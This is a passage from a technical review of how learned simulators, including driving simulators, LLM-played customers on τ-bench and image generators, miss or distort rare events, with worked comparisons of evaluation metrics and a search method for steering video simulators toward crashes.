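Wang, Xiang and colleagues blame recordings made from a single car. If a driver brakes for an obstacle that the recording car can't see, the simulator learns that drivers brake for no reason. The team trained a second network to rate candidate moves using the whole scene, then made low-rated moves less likely. This cut collisions by 31%.

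Common benchmarks wouldn't show whether such a correction had gone too far. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) assumes that people almost never collide, so it treats fewer collisions as better. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge compares simulated and recorded traffic on several measures, including the likelihood of a collision. But if the recordings contain no crashes, a simulator in which crashes are impossible gets the best possible score on that measure.

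### Five junctions in Leeds

To compare simulated crashes with real ones, researchers need crash records for the same roads. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used police records from 2021 to 2023 for five junctions in Leeds. It simulated five hours of morning traffic at each junction with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The table shows four of the junctions. The last two columns are estimates from near misses, explained below.

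| Recorded crashes in three years | Plausible crashes per year (95% interval) | Simulated crashes, scaled to a year | Near-miss estimate, each hour fitted separately | Near-miss estimate, hours pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21–2.92 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.08–2.41 | 1,752 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.15–5.25 | 47,304 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 0.01–1.86 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The two large figures correspond to one crash and 27 crashes in five simulated hours. Scaling them up to a year treats every hour as rush hour, but that can't explain an excess of several thousand times. The zeros are much less informative because, by the rule of three, no crashes in five hours is compatible with more than 5,000 a year. For a junction with one real crash a year, an accurate simulator would produce one crash every 8,760 simulated hours on average, and each simulated hour took about ten hours to compute.

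Near-crashes are more common than crashes, so their frequency can be measured more precisely. The 100-Car study, which filmed everyday driving, recorded 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022). Chance alone makes a count of 68 uncertain by about 24%, and a count of 760 by about 7%.

Liu, Prato and Markkula measured the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, in each simulated encounter. They fitted a curve to the shortest times and extended it to zero, which means a crash. Their crash estimates fell within the plausible range at all five junctions when they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, and at three when they pooled the hours.

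This suggests that the simulator learned near misses, which are common in its training data, better than crashes. The test is weak, though, because a junction with one crash in three years fits almost any low estimate. The method also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted tail. At the first junction in the table, the two ways of fitting the same simulated traffic give estimates that differ by a factor of about 180. At the second, the pooled curve ends at a time to collision of about 0.2 seconds, so it gives a crash zero probability, even though the simulated cars collided there once.

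### Matching the crash rate of a roundabout

Yan and colleagues corrected a learned simulator so that its crash rate matched the real one. They studied a two-lane Ann Arbor roundabout that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan and roadside sensors that track every vehicle. Their network predicts where all the vehicles will be 0.4 seconds later. On its own it produced far too many crashes, so they added a filter. When the predicted positions include a crash, the program either keeps it, with a certain probability, or uses a second network to move the vehicles apart.

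They set that probability by trial. Starting from a guess, they ran the simulator, measured its crash rate and updated the probability:

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate).

If the simulator crashes 100 times too often when it keeps half of the predicted crashes, the next guess for the fraction to keep is 0.005. They repeated this until the simulated and real crash rates agreed, and then adjusted each type of crash separately. For example, if rear-end crashes made up 20% of simulated crashes but 30% of those in police reports, the program would keep rear-end crashes 1.5 times as often.

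In about 15,000 simulated hours, the corrected simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. Yan and colleagues set the filter using the real crash rate and mix of crash types, so the simulator's agreement with both shows that the filter works but isn't a successful prediction. The simulator also closely reproduced the severity of crashes, the distances between vehicles in near misses, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. These results are better evidence because the team did not use those quantities to set the filter.

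Even when the total number of crashes is right, the simulator can still link them to the wrong situations, because the filter keeps all crashes of one type with the same probability, whatever led to them. The correction also requires a crash record, so engineers can't use it to estimate how dangerous a roundabout will be before it is built. Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently around self-driving cars.

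Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, simulate the causes of crashes instead of filtering outcomes. Each simulated driver occasionally and briefly overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles. The program then adjusts the probability of each kind of human error until the simulated crash types match real statistics. Crashes can then develop over several seconds, which gives the car under test a chance to respond. The method still needs crash statistics to set the error rates.

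### An event on request and an event at its natural rate

Many driving simulators can produce a crash whenever an engineer asks for one. As with StormGen's storms, this doesn't show how often the simulator would produce one otherwise. The overall chance of a crash is

P(crash) = Σ P(situation) × P(crash | situation),

summed over all situations, each counted once. Simulating a situation on request helps to estimate the second factor, which is how well the car copes with it. The first factor, how often the situation arises, has to come from elsewhere.

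Several recent evaluations test only events that the simulator was asked to produce. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) scores a crash generator by how often it produces the requested type of collision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that its generated crashes match the mix of real crash types better than those from other methods. A generator could match that mix and still produce crashes a thousand times too often. In *Scenario Dreamer* (2025), changing one setting made simulated drivers more dangerous and raised the collision rate by 7 percentage points. A collision rate that an engineer can choose this way is not a prediction about real traffic. A later section covers automatic searches for dangerous events, including StressDream's driving tests.

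The Waymo World Model is the most ambitious example. Waymo (2026) announced it in February as an adaptation of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general simulator of interactive 3D scenes. It generates both camera images and lidar data, the laser measurements that give a car precise distances. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road and other vehicles, or making the car drive differently. Waymo says the model can show situations its cars never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos.

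The examples support the claim that the model can show such scenes. They also fit the earlier suggestion that broad pretraining can fill gaps in a specialised recording. But Waymo published no measurements with the announcement, and The Decoder, a news site, noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. The examples therefore don't establish whether the elephant moves realistically, or how often a simulated driver runs a red light unprompted.

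For some of Waymo's uses of simulation, it matters a great deal that driver behaviours occur at their natural rate. One example is replaying a real drive to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. If simulated drivers give way more reliably than real ones, the replay will too often show that going ahead was safe.

When engineers make a dangerous event more frequent in simulation, they can still estimate how often crashes would naturally follow from it if they know how much they raised its frequency. Liu, Wang and colleagues do this with importance weights, multiplying each result by P/q, where P is the probability of the simulated traffic under normal conditions and q is its probability in the more dangerous version. Suppose a dangerous lane change normally occurs in 1 drive in 10,000 and engineers raise this to 1 in 10. Each crash that follows one then counts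 as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 drives produce 20 such crashes, the estimated natural rate is 0.02 crashes per 1,000 drives, or 1 in 50,000.

This saves a lot of simulation, but it can only recover the rate the simulator's normal traffic would have produced. If dangerous lane changes are ten times as common on real roads as in that traffic, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many drives the engineers run. They also have to account for the extra events when they train a policy. Otherwise, it will learn to drive as if one trip in ten involved a dangerous lane change.

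### Customers who are too easy to help

Companies often test chatbots on customers played by language models. A standard test is τ-bench, in which an agent helps customers of an airline or a shop by looking up and changing records in a database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, who played the same roles in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They compared these people with 31 language models playing the customers, keeping the agent the same. The table compares the people with one of these models, GPT-4o.

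| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode without putting them in a sentence, supplied other details only when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, gave the information it had without being asked, and finished in three turns. It didn't withhold information as the person did, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did.

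The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. That top figure is probably partly luck, because it is the highest of many, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following their role instructions. A simulated customer can therefore make an agent look worse for reasons unrelated to realism. The study also didn't vary politeness and complete information separately, so it can't show how much each contributed to the higher success rates.

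The evidence on anger is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers made fewer accusations than people. But in a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, emotional words appeared in 1.3% of messages from both people and the model GPT-5-mini. Counting emotional words can miss frustration. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation", which contains none.

Asking simulated users to behave more realistically didn't reliably work. In the same 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but its rate of emotional words fell to 0.7%. It expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people, and became less similar to people overall. More capable models weren't consistently more realistic either.

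### Which tasks and which people

An average success rate can hide errors in both directions. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels. They recruited about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks with the same agent.

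With simulated customers, the agent's success rate averaged 50% over the six levels, because the researchers had selected the tasks that way. With people in the United States, the average was fairly close, at 45%, but the results differed more at some levels. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39% of people.

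The first difference may partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They measured difficulty from only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. The same selection effect made extreme weather forecasts look too mild. Selection can't easily explain the second difference, because the average simulated success rate over all the shopping tasks was 68%, so tasks selected at 60% should on average do slightly better when rerun, not worse.

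The simulated customers also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded in 39% of tasks with the first group and 51% with the second, and the simulated results were further from those of the first. Simulating a single style of speech can therefore leave out a whole group of users as well as rare behaviour.

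Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer caused 28 of the failures with people and 18 of the failures with simulated customers. Chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in 20. If the difference is real, simulated customers misunderstand or ignore the agent too rarely, and engineers who rely on them will focus on the agent's mistakes.

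Neither study measured how often customers gave up. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role badly. These may have included people who lost patience, so the remaining data may contain too few customers who gave up. When the researchers checked the model's judgments on 51 conversations, it had rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

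Language models can also stand in for the software tools an agent uses, such as a booking system. These studies don't test that, because the agent used the same tools with people and with simulated customers. An engineer could test it by taking recorded requests to the real tool, including those that failed, sending them to the stand-in, and counting how often it returns an error. Errors are easier to count than angry customers because software logs record them, although the logs may not show when a tool returned a wrong answer without an error message.

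### When the record misses events too

Police don't learn of every crash. If they record half of them, a simulator adjusted to match police records will produce half as many crashes as real traffic, yet agree perfectly with those records. Uneven reporting also distorts the proportion of severe crashes. If 10% of crashes are severe, and police record all of these but only a quarter of the minor ones, severe crashes will make up 31% of the record, and a simulator matched to it will produce too high a share of them.

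Even with under-reporting, a simulator that produces clearly fewer crashes than the record must be leaving some out, because the real number is at least as high as the recorded number. By the earlier two-sample calculation, even a few recorded crashes can reveal this if the simulated sample is large enough. A simulator that produces somewhat more crashes than the record might be right, but under-reporting can't plausibly explain the thousands of extra crashes in Leeds.

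The same reasoning applies to customers. People paid to play a role have less at stake than someone who has lost a booking, so they probably get angry and give up less often. If simulated customers show less anger than these participants, they almost certainly show too little. If they show the same amount, as in the count of emotional words, they may still show less than real customers.

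## Comparing simulated samples with held-out recordings

Counting slips only works if an engineer already suspects that slips are missing. Tests developed for image generators compare a model's whole output with real data, so they might reveal an omission that nobody thought of. The real data must be held out from training, because otherwise a model that had memorised its training recording would look perfect.

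Suppose an engineer holds back 10,000 real ramp steps, ten of which are slips from ten different crossings. The simulator generates 10,000 ramp steps with no slips, but gets everything else right.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Recall, as defined earlier, depends on what a model can produce, which nobody can observe directly. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) estimates it from nearest neighbours. The method first turns each sample into a list of numbers called features, usually with a pretrained image network, so that similar samples lie close together. It then draws a ball around each simulated sample, reaching to its k-th nearest simulated neighbour. The estimated recall is the share of real samples inside at least one of these balls. Precision is the share of simulated samples inside at least one ball drawn the same way around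 the real samples. Precision measures realism, so a missing slip doesn't lower it.

If a simulated sample is far from all the others, its ball can be so large that it contains real samples that look nothing like it. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that outputs only the two training samples that are furthest apart. With k = 1, each ball reaches to the other sample, and precision and recall are both about 1.

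*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) found that this version of recall missed some dropped modes, and proposed two measures that use only balls around real samples. Coverage, in this narrower sense, is the share of these balls that contain at least one simulated sample. Density is the average number of these balls that each simulated sample falls in, divided by k. Density measures realism, but a few odd real samples can inflate it. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) describes an image generator with a density of 2.47, although the ideal is supposed to be 1. Four unusual real photographs each had more than 10,000 generated pictures in their balls.

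If the real and simulated sets are equally large, a perfect simulator has an average coverage of about 0.969 for the common choice k = 5. The ball around a real sample contains no simulated sample only if the k nearest samples, real and simulated together, are all real, which has a probability of (1/2)^k, or about 3%. The table compares a correct simulator with the slip-free one, assuming that slips lie close to each other and far from ordinary steps.

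| Measure | Correct simulator | Slip-free simulator | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (ideal value) | 1 | 0.999 | – |
| Coverage (k = 5) | 0.969 | 0.968 | at least 0.002 |
| Slips in 10,000 steps | 10 | 0 | about 3 |

Each slip contributes one ten-thousandth of the recall or coverage score, so losing all ten changes either score by only about 0.001. The count of slips, however, falls from ten to zero, and by the two-sample formula given earlier, chance alone would put all ten in the real set about once in 1,000 times.

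Coverage also overstates how well the simulator reproduces slips when they are present but too rare. If the simulator slips at half the true rate, the chance that a slip's ball is empty rises only to (2/3)^5, or 13%, so 87% of real slips still count as covered, even though the ramp already looks like the better route. In a test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 while the diversity of the generated data increased.

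The error is worse when the held-out data contains only one slip. The slip's five nearest real neighbours are then ordinary steps, so its ball extends out to them. 97% of the time, the ball contains a simulated ordinary step, and coverage counts the slip as covered even though the simulator never produces one. Coverage can reliably show that an event is missing only if the held-out data contains more than k examples of it.

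Nearest neighbours are also less informative when each sample consists of many numbers. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) found that precision and recall became distorted unless the number of samples grew at least exponentially with the number of dimensions. Above 64 dimensions, adding samples made almost no difference. A transition of the walking robot that Singh audited has 102 dimensions: 45 for the starting state, 12 for the action and 45 for the next state.

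*All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) provides a set of basic checks for such measures. In one check, real and generated data differ completely in one dimension and match in many others, much as a slip might change only a robot's tilt. Salvy and colleagues ran the checks on seven coverage measures, including their own, and all seven failed this one.

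### Counting the samples in each neighbourhood

Clipped Coverage, the measure that Salvy and colleagues propose, counts the simulated samples in each real ball instead of checking for at least one. If nᵢ simulated samples fall in the ball around real sample i, the raw score is

(1/N) Σ min(nᵢ / k, 1),

where N is the number of real samples. They then rescale it so that a simulated set in which a share x of the samples is useless scores 1 − x. Slips at half the true rate would therefore lower the score more than they lower ordinary coverage.

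To test the score on a rare mode, Salvy and colleagues compared two sets of 20,000 photographs from eight classes and added up to 25 pictures of trucks to the real set only. The score fell as the number of trucks grew. They report a response even when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be a quarter of one picture. With 25 trucks, or about 0.125%, a correctly calibrated score should fall by about 0.001. A researcher can see such a small drop by adding trucks to an otherwise fixed set, but an engineer with one recording and one simulator has no such baseline. In another test, the score's standard deviation across different sets of 50,000 images was up to 0.008. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it would be up to about 0.02 for 10,000 ramp steps.

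Restricting a program's sampling can improve its overall score, even though it tends to remove rare events. Salvy and colleagues limited the starting noise of a bedroom-picture generator. A moderate limit raised Clipped Coverage because the generator covered common kinds of bedroom better. A stricter limit lowered the score and left many real pictures with no generated picture near them.

*CADMA* also draws balls around real samples, but it pairs them one-to-one with simulated samples inside those balls, making as many pairs as possible. Its main score is the share of real samples that get a partner. Its "mode dropping" score is ordinary coverage minus that share, which gives the share of real samples that have a simulated sample in their ball but no partner. Its "mode collapse" score is the number of simulated samples that lie in a real ball but have no partner, divided by the number of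 real samples. The table shows what happens to the ten real slips.

| Simulated slips | Real slips that count as covered | Real slips with a partner | Contribution to "mode dropping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 10 | about 0 |
| 1 | up to 10 | 1 | up to 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mode-dropping score is therefore no higher for a simulator that never produces a slip than for a correct one. Omitting slips entirely lowers only the main score, by just 0.001 over all 10,000 steps.

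*CADMA* demonstrates this on seven clusters of points. It gradually moved simulated points from six clusters into the seventh, so the correct coverage fell in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. The main score followed that line with an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.025 for Clipped Coverage, 0.204 for ordinary coverage and 0.206 for recall. The mode-collapse score rose as points piled up in the seventh cluster. The mode-dropping score rose at first but fell at the end, when the other six clusters were empty. The test shows that the scores distinguish mode collapse from mode dropping, but it removed six-sevenths of the data, so it doesn't show that they can detect the loss of 0.1%.

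The separate scores are more useful for common outcomes. Strong guidance raised one image generator's main score, where higher is better, from 0.786 to 0.826, but it also raised the mode-collapse score from 0.042 to 0.145.

To find a rare event, an engineer can look at the individual samples behind the score. *CADMA* showed that the image generator StyleGAN-XL produced too many red cars and failed to produce old-style aircraft and roosters. On the ramp, the engineer could inspect every real step whose ball contains no simulated step. With k = 5, there would be about 320 such steps, and ten of them would be slips, which is one in 32 compared with one in 1,000 in the whole recording. *CADMA* normally uses k = 70, which is more than the number of recorded slips, so a slip's ball could reach ordinary steps. It limits each ball's radius to the average, but this keeps ordinary steps out only if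 they are far enough from the slips.

### Counts over bins and classes

Another approach is to sort all samples into bins and compare the counts. Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, group the real samples into K clusters and assign each generated sample to the cluster with the nearest centre. If a bin holds a share p_real of the real samples and p_sim of the simulated ones, the test statistic is

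z = (p_real − p_sim) / √(P(1 − P)(1/n_real + 1/n_sim)),

where P is the bin's share of all samples together. A bin counts as different if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which should happen by chance in 5% of bins.

When photographs of faces were sorted into 100 bins, 94% of the bins differed for the worst generative adversarial network and 42% for the best. A Gaussian mixture model produced blurrier faces, but only 21% of its bins differed. Held-out real photographs differed in 12% of bins, which is a more realistic baseline than the 5% expected by chance. Many bins corresponded to visible features such as hats or sunglasses, so looking at them also showed which kinds of face were missing.

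For the ramp, the result depends on which bin the slips fall into. If they have a bin to themselves, z is 3.2, but if they share one with 90 ordinary steps, z is only 0.7. Even a separate bin adds just one percentage point to the share of bins counted as different. Ten slips against none would be significant if the engineer had chosen in advance to test for slips, but it isn't after the usual correction for testing 100 bins. If the slips have their own bin, generating 100,000 simulated steps instead of 10,000 would make the difference significant even after that correction.

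*PQMass* (Lemos, Sharief and colleagues, 2025) combines all the bins into one chi-squared test. As *Beyond $\chi^2$* (2026) describes it, the program picks random samples as seeds, assigns every other sample to the nearest seed, and compares the counts in the resulting regions. It averages the result over many random divisions and shuffles the labels to find how large a difference chance would produce. With 100 regions, the basic chi-squared statistic for a correct simulator averages 99, with a standard deviation of 14. Ten missing slips add only about 10, even if they have their own region.

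Testing one quantity at a time doesn't help much either. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) supplements PQMass with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails. Neither would detect the missing slips from the robot's tilt. The slips create a gap of about 0.001, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires a gap of about 0.019 at this sample size.

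Counting the samples in each named class is more sensitive. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) trained a classifier on labelled photographs and used it to label the output of five generative adversarial networks. The training data contained equally many pictures of each class, but none of the five networks reproduced that balance.

Such a classifier has to be extremely accurate for rare events. If it mistakes one ordinary step in 1,000 for a slip, it will report about 20 slips in the real set and 10 in the simulated one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this skewed toward the real set about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the split a perfect classifier would report. Class counts also don't show a loss of variety within a class, as with the generated pictures of bags described earlier.

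### A classifier that separates real from simulated

An engineer can also train a classifier to tell real samples from simulated ones, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposes. The engineer trains it on half of each set and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier can't tell the two apart. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) shuffles the labels and recomputes the accuracy many times to find how far above 50% it could rise by chance.

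Accuracy is a poor way to detect a rare omission, as the earlier example of a perfect discriminator showed. On the ramp, the best possible classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time, while the accuracy of random guessing varies by about half a percentage point. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) notes that accuracy is typically close to 50% and warns against confusing it with the probability that the two distributions agree. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023), a study of simulated particle collisions, reports an accuracy just above 50% and attributes the small excess to poorly modelled tails.

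High accuracy can be equally unhelpful. In one example from *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), a classifier distinguished both generated distributions from the data with 100% accuracy, so its score couldn't rank them. If a video simulator slightly blurs every frame, a classifier could identify its output from the blur alone, without learning anything about slips. The judge that learned to recognise Prophet's visual style had the same problem.

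The classifier's confidence in individual samples is more informative than its accuracy. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses a ratio that is equivalent to

r(x) = 2p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p is the real density and q the simulated one. The ratio is 1 where they agree, close to 0 for invented outcomes and close to 2 for missing ones. With equally large sets, it is twice the probability that an ideal classifier gives to "real". The engineer can sort the held-out real steps by this value and look at those near 2. With a perfect classifier, these would be the slips. A real classifier would have seen only about five slips in training, so it might not have learned to recognise them.

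### Log-likelihood for each kind of event

If the simulator gives explicit probabilities, the engineer can test it without generating any samples. The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood of all the held-out steps, but the table averages ordinary steps and slips separately. It compares a correct simulator with one that gives every ramp step a 1 in 50,000 chance of a slip. The figures cover only whether the robot slips.

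| Measure on the held-out steps | Correct simulator | Slips at 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, all 10,000 steps | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Average loss, 9,990 ordinary steps | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Average loss, 10 slips | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Sum of predicted slip probabilities | 10 | 0.2 |

The overall averages differ by only 0.003, but the averages for slips differ by 3.9, which means the faulty simulator gives each real slip a fiftieth of the correct probability. The separate score for slips isn't enough, because a simulator that predicted slips everywhere would score very well on it. The last row therefore checks calibration, as with the weather models. The predicted probabilities should add up to about the number of slips that occurred.

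This calculation is harder when the simulator predicts continuous states or images. Its likelihood is then the density at one exact next state, so a low value might mean that the simulator produces slips often enough but gets their details wrong. The engineer can instead draw many next states from each recorded state and action and count the slips among them. Sampling also shows whether a low temperature or truncation removes slips, which the trained model's likelihood doesn't show.

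Some models don't supply a usable likelihood. Richardson and Weiss explain that a generative adversarial network only produces samples, and that turning it into a full probability model requires an arbitrary choice of noise and an intractable calculation.

### How many distinct outputs a simulator has

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, test a generator's variety without comparing it with real data. Their method uses the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance of a duplicate among s samples is about

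1 − e^(−s²/(2N)).

The tester generates a batch of s samples, uses a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any are duplicates. If about half of such batches contain duplicates, N is roughly s² or less.

For DCGAN, an early image generator trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, 400 generated faces were enough to find near-duplicates. This suggests that it can produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training data. Another generator, ALI, needed 1,000 faces, which suggests about a million. Arora and Zhang varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator, though they did not remove modes on purpose. The estimated number of distinct faces grew with the discriminator's size and then levelled off.

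The test can't detect that slips are missing, because a simulator may produce millions of different ramp crossings without one, and removing 0.1% of its outputs hardly changes N. A duplicate also doesn't prove that variety is low overall. If a generator produces one picture 10% of the time, 20 samples will probably contain a duplicate, however varied the other 90% of its outputs are. The test works poorly on blurry images because people can't tell whether two of them show the same thing.

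For a simulator, the test is most useful when every rollout has the same starting point and the same actions. If hundreds of these rollouts are nearly identical, the simulator has lost most of its randomness. Singh's robot simulator would probably fail this test, because its predicted standard deviation had shrunk almost to zero.

### Matching the state and the action

Image tests check whether a set of pictures has the right mix, but a simulator also has to produce the right outcomes in the right situations. Suppose the recording covers the whole floor, and a tenth of the robot's steps are on the ramp. All ten recorded slips happen on the ramp, while the simulator spreads ten slips evenly over the robot's path, which puts only one on the ramp. The total counts match, but the ramp counts are ten and one, and chance would produce a difference this large in the same direction less than 1% of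 the time.

The engineer should start the simulator from each recorded state, apply the recorded action, and compare whole transitions (state, action and next state) instead of next states alone. If the engineer compares free rollouts instead, a difference may only mean that the simulated and real robots visited different states. Where exact matching is impossible, the classifier test in *Conformal C2ST* (2025) could help, because it builds on a method for comparing outcomes when the conditions occur at different rates in the two sets.

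Matching leaves another problem, which is that reality supplies only one outcome for each state and action. The simulator can predict the next step a thousand times from the same state, but a real robot rarely returns to exactly the same one. Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, point out that bin tests such as PQMass and ordinary classifier tests need several real outcomes per condition to check each conditional distribution. Their score needs only one. For each recorded transition, the program draws N simulated outcomes, chooses a random centre, and draws a ball around it that reaches to one further simulated outcome. If n of the N outcomes lie inside the ball, the transition scores

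- (n + 1) / (N + 2) if the real outcome is also inside
- (N − n + 1) / (N + 2) if it is outside.

Because one simulated outcome sets the ball's size, the share of simulated outcomes inside it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With many simulated outcomes, a correct simulator scores 2/3 on average. A lower score suggests the simulator's predictions are too narrow, and a higher score suggests they are too broad. A score of 1/2 means real and simulated outcomes don't overlap. In one test, a diffusion model of handwritten digits scored close to 2/3, and a weaker generator scored about 0.56.

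MIRA solves the problem of single outcomes, but because it is an average, it can miss rare events. Ten slips that the simulator could never produce would each score about 1/2 instead of 2/3, which lowers the average over 10,000 transitions by 0.0002, well below the standard error of 0.0024 at that sample size. Sharief and colleagues also note that an incorrect model can score 2/3.

### Features that hide the event

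Every test based on distance or clusters can fail if the features don't represent the event. Richardson and Weiss warn that features from a pretrained network omit whatever its original training led it to discard. For example, a network trained to recognise a robot in any position might give an upright robot and a fallen one similar features. Richardson and Weiss used raw pixels instead, but a small object changes few of them. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* found that, for images very unlike ordinary photographs, a network with random weights gave better features than one trained on ordinary photographs.

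Tests on text have similar problems, which matters when evaluating simulated chatbot users. *SOL* (2026) compared two ways of sampling from the same language model. The better method scored 6.6 percentage points higher on recall and 1.9 points higher on coverage, but the coverage gain shrank to 0.25 points when k was 10. An engineer should therefore check that the features separate real examples of a known event from ordinary ones before trusting any overall score.

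### Finding an event first and counting it afterwards

Class counts and per-class likelihood require the engineer to name the event and recognise it reliably. Recall, coverage, *CADMA*, automatic bins, classifiers and MIRA need neither, but their overall scores are too insensitive to show that an event as rare as the slip is missing. The birthday test doesn't require a named event either, but it measures only variety.

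An engineer can combine the two kinds of test by splitting the held-out recording in half, keeping each crossing whole. In the first half, the engineer inspects the real steps that have no simulated neighbour or that a classifier confidently labels as real. If several of them are slips, the engineer then counts slips in the second half, which contains about five in 5,000 steps. If 50,000 matching simulated steps contain none, the earlier two-sample calculation applies, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Splitting the recording also removes the need to correct for the other events that might have turned up. The method can't find an event that is also absent from the held-out recording.

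## Searching for the event and reading the simulator's own uncertainty

When there are too few real examples of an event to compare with simulated ones, an engineer can still examine the simulator directly. The engineer can search for the event and, if it turns up, estimate how often the simulator produces it. The engineer can also look for signs that the simulator is unreliable in situations where the event might occur.

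### Steering a video simulator toward an accident

Many diffusion simulators draw all their random noise at the start, so for given starting images and actions, that noise alone determines which future appears. A program can therefore adjust the noise until the video shows an accident, instead of drawing noise at random and waiting for one.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, present a search of this kind, called StressDream. The user describes the event in words, such as "a collision occurs". The simulator generates a video, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) judges whether the video matches the description. The main part of the score is

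log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the judge gives to each answer. The program estimates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and generates a new video. It repeats this 10 or 20 times.

Without a restriction, the search drifts toward noise unlike any used in training, and the videos show impossible scenes. StressDream therefore penalises noise with unusual statistics. The driving simulator in the study starts from 921,600 random numbers. The length of this noise vector (the square root of the sum of squares) is almost always within a few units of 960, so the penalty grows as the length moves away from 960. Two further terms discourage correlations and repeating patterns in the noise.

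Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a toy car that reverses its steering command at random on 20% of steps and fails if it enters a small circle. Because they knew these rules, they could work out which of 5,000 action sequences had any chance of failure. StressDream found most of the possible failures and seldom invented impossible ones. Random sampling often missed possible failures, even with ten samples per sequence. Without the penalty on unusual noise, the search produced failures for many sequences that could not fail.

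### Twenty search steps against forty random samples

The test closest to the problem of rare events used five driving cases, including a pedestrian crossing, a traffic light changing and a collision. In each case, Seo and colleagues compared the result of 20 StressDream optimisation steps with the best of 40 random videos. A separate model, Gemini 3.0, scored how well the videos matched the descriptions, and StressDream scored higher.

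Five cases are too few to show how reliably the search works. The comparison also doesn't establish that the events were very rare in the simulator, because an event that occurs in 1% of videos has a 67% chance of being absent from 40 random ones, and an event that occurs in 5% has a 13% chance. Searching is still attractive because random sampling is slow for rare events. At three minutes per video, the 3,000 random videos needed to be 95% sure of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event would take more than six days.

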